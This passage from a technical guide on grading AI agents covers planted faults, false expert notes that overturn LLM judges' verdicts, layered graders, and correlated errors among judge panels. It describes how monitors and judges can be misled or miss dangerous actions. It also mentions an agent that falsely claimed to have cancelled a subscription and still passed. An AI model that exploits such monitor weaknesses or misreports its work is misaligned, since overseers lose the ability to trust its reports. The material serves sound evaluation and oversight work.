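Choosing the better of two runs is easier than grading one. A lenient judge could pick the original every time and still accept the damaged version when grading it alone. To measure false accepts, the developer has to show the judge each run separately, as Mohammadi did.

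A planted fault must also make the action unacceptable, and it may not when several actions are acceptable. Replacing the airline agent's refusal with an offer of another flight changes the tool and the wording, but the new action is just as defensible. Removing a step may remove only a redundant look-up. The safest faults to plant are those that break an explicit rule, such as cancelling an uninsured economy ticket after the 24-hour limit.

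Planted faults can be easier to catch than natural ones because they tend to be abrupt and leave traces. In some of Mohammadi's runs, the planted fault changed the refund amount but left the original amount in the agent's reply, which gave the judge a second clue. A real agent usually gives a reason for its mistake, and its later steps are consistent with the mistake. The same judge caught most of the planted early stops but fewer than half of the natural ones.

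Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural mistakes. A natural mistake often leads to error messages, repeated attempts and further mistakes that can alert a judge, while a planted fault may be a single wrong digit in an otherwise perfect run. *Aegis* (2025), a collection of 9,533 runs with planted errors, found that its runs differed from real failures about as much as two sets of real failures differed from each other. The comparison used the overall meaning of the text, so it doesn't show that the errors were equally hard to find. Planted faults are good for discovering what a judge can't detect, but error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction should come from natural actions.

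A developer can also plant a false cue in the judge's instructions without changing the run. *Grounded but Not Immune*, which supplied the earlier example of a false expert note, tested four judges on five sets of tasks. All the judges could run code and inspect the results of the agent's work. Each judge first graded a run three times without a note, and the majority grade became its verdict. It then graded the run three more times with a note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict.

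The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run overturned about 10%. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to push towards failing good work than towards passing bad work, so this bias can cause false rejects even in a normally lenient judge.

In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then adopted the expert's verdict anyway. A warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for one judge. But it also reduced the cases in which a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. A judge that is supposed to provide a second opinion should therefore not be shown the earlier verdict.

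### Using several graders in sequence

Each kind of grader is reliable on different actions, so it makes sense to use them in order:

1. **Fixed prohibitions.** Code rejects any action that clearly breaks a rule.
2. **Reference match.** An action that matches a trusted reference passes. One that doesn't match goes to the next grader.
3. **Rubric judge.** A model grades the remaining actions against written criteria.
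4. **A person.** Somebody decides the cases in which the judge is unsure or a mistake would be costly.

In the airline case, the first grader rejects the forbidden cancellation, the second passes the refusal, and the third evaluates the offer of another flight. The check for prohibitions comes before the comparison with the reference because some answer keys contain forbidden actions. Wahi recommends that a rejection by code always override a model's approval. This works only if the rules are right. *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service test with 53 such rules, reports an error if a task refers to a rule that doesn't exist, so this mistake in the test doesn't count against the agent.

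For the last step, *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes sending a request to a person if either its risk score or the judge's stated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The risk score is needed because a judge can report high confidence and still be wrong. Mohammadi's judge reported 92% confidence when it passed a run in which the agent falsely claimed to have cancelled a subscription.

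*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested rules combined with a judge on 630 actions such as shell commands and cloud operations. The rules alone missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions. Adding a judge that could overrule them only when it was confident reduced this to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. The project team wrote these test cases and added rules when a case exposed a gap, so the rules probably did better here than they would on new actions.

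If graders made their errors independently, their miss rates would multiply, and a few mediocre graders would make an excellent one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions that should have been blocked:

| Pair of graders | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
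| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed different actions, while the two judges often missed the same ones. Some of that overlap may occur because some actions are hard for any model, but the data can't show how much.

In these figures, an action counts as caught if a grader refers it to a person. That is optimistic if the person is inattentive, as Anthropic's testers often were. Counting referrals as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, so a report on combined graders should give the figures both ways.

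Larger panels of judges have the same weakness. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel provides about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten small judges choosing between pairs of answers, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors tended to fall on the same questions.

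Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time; if their errors had been independent, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%.

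A second model judge may add much less than a rule or an attentive person. The error rate of a sequence of graders has to be measured on a labelled sample of its final verdicts. Multiplying the graders' separate miss rates assumes their errors are independent, and can make the sequence look several times safer than it is. The sample should include actions that passed by matching a reference, because no later grader checks them.
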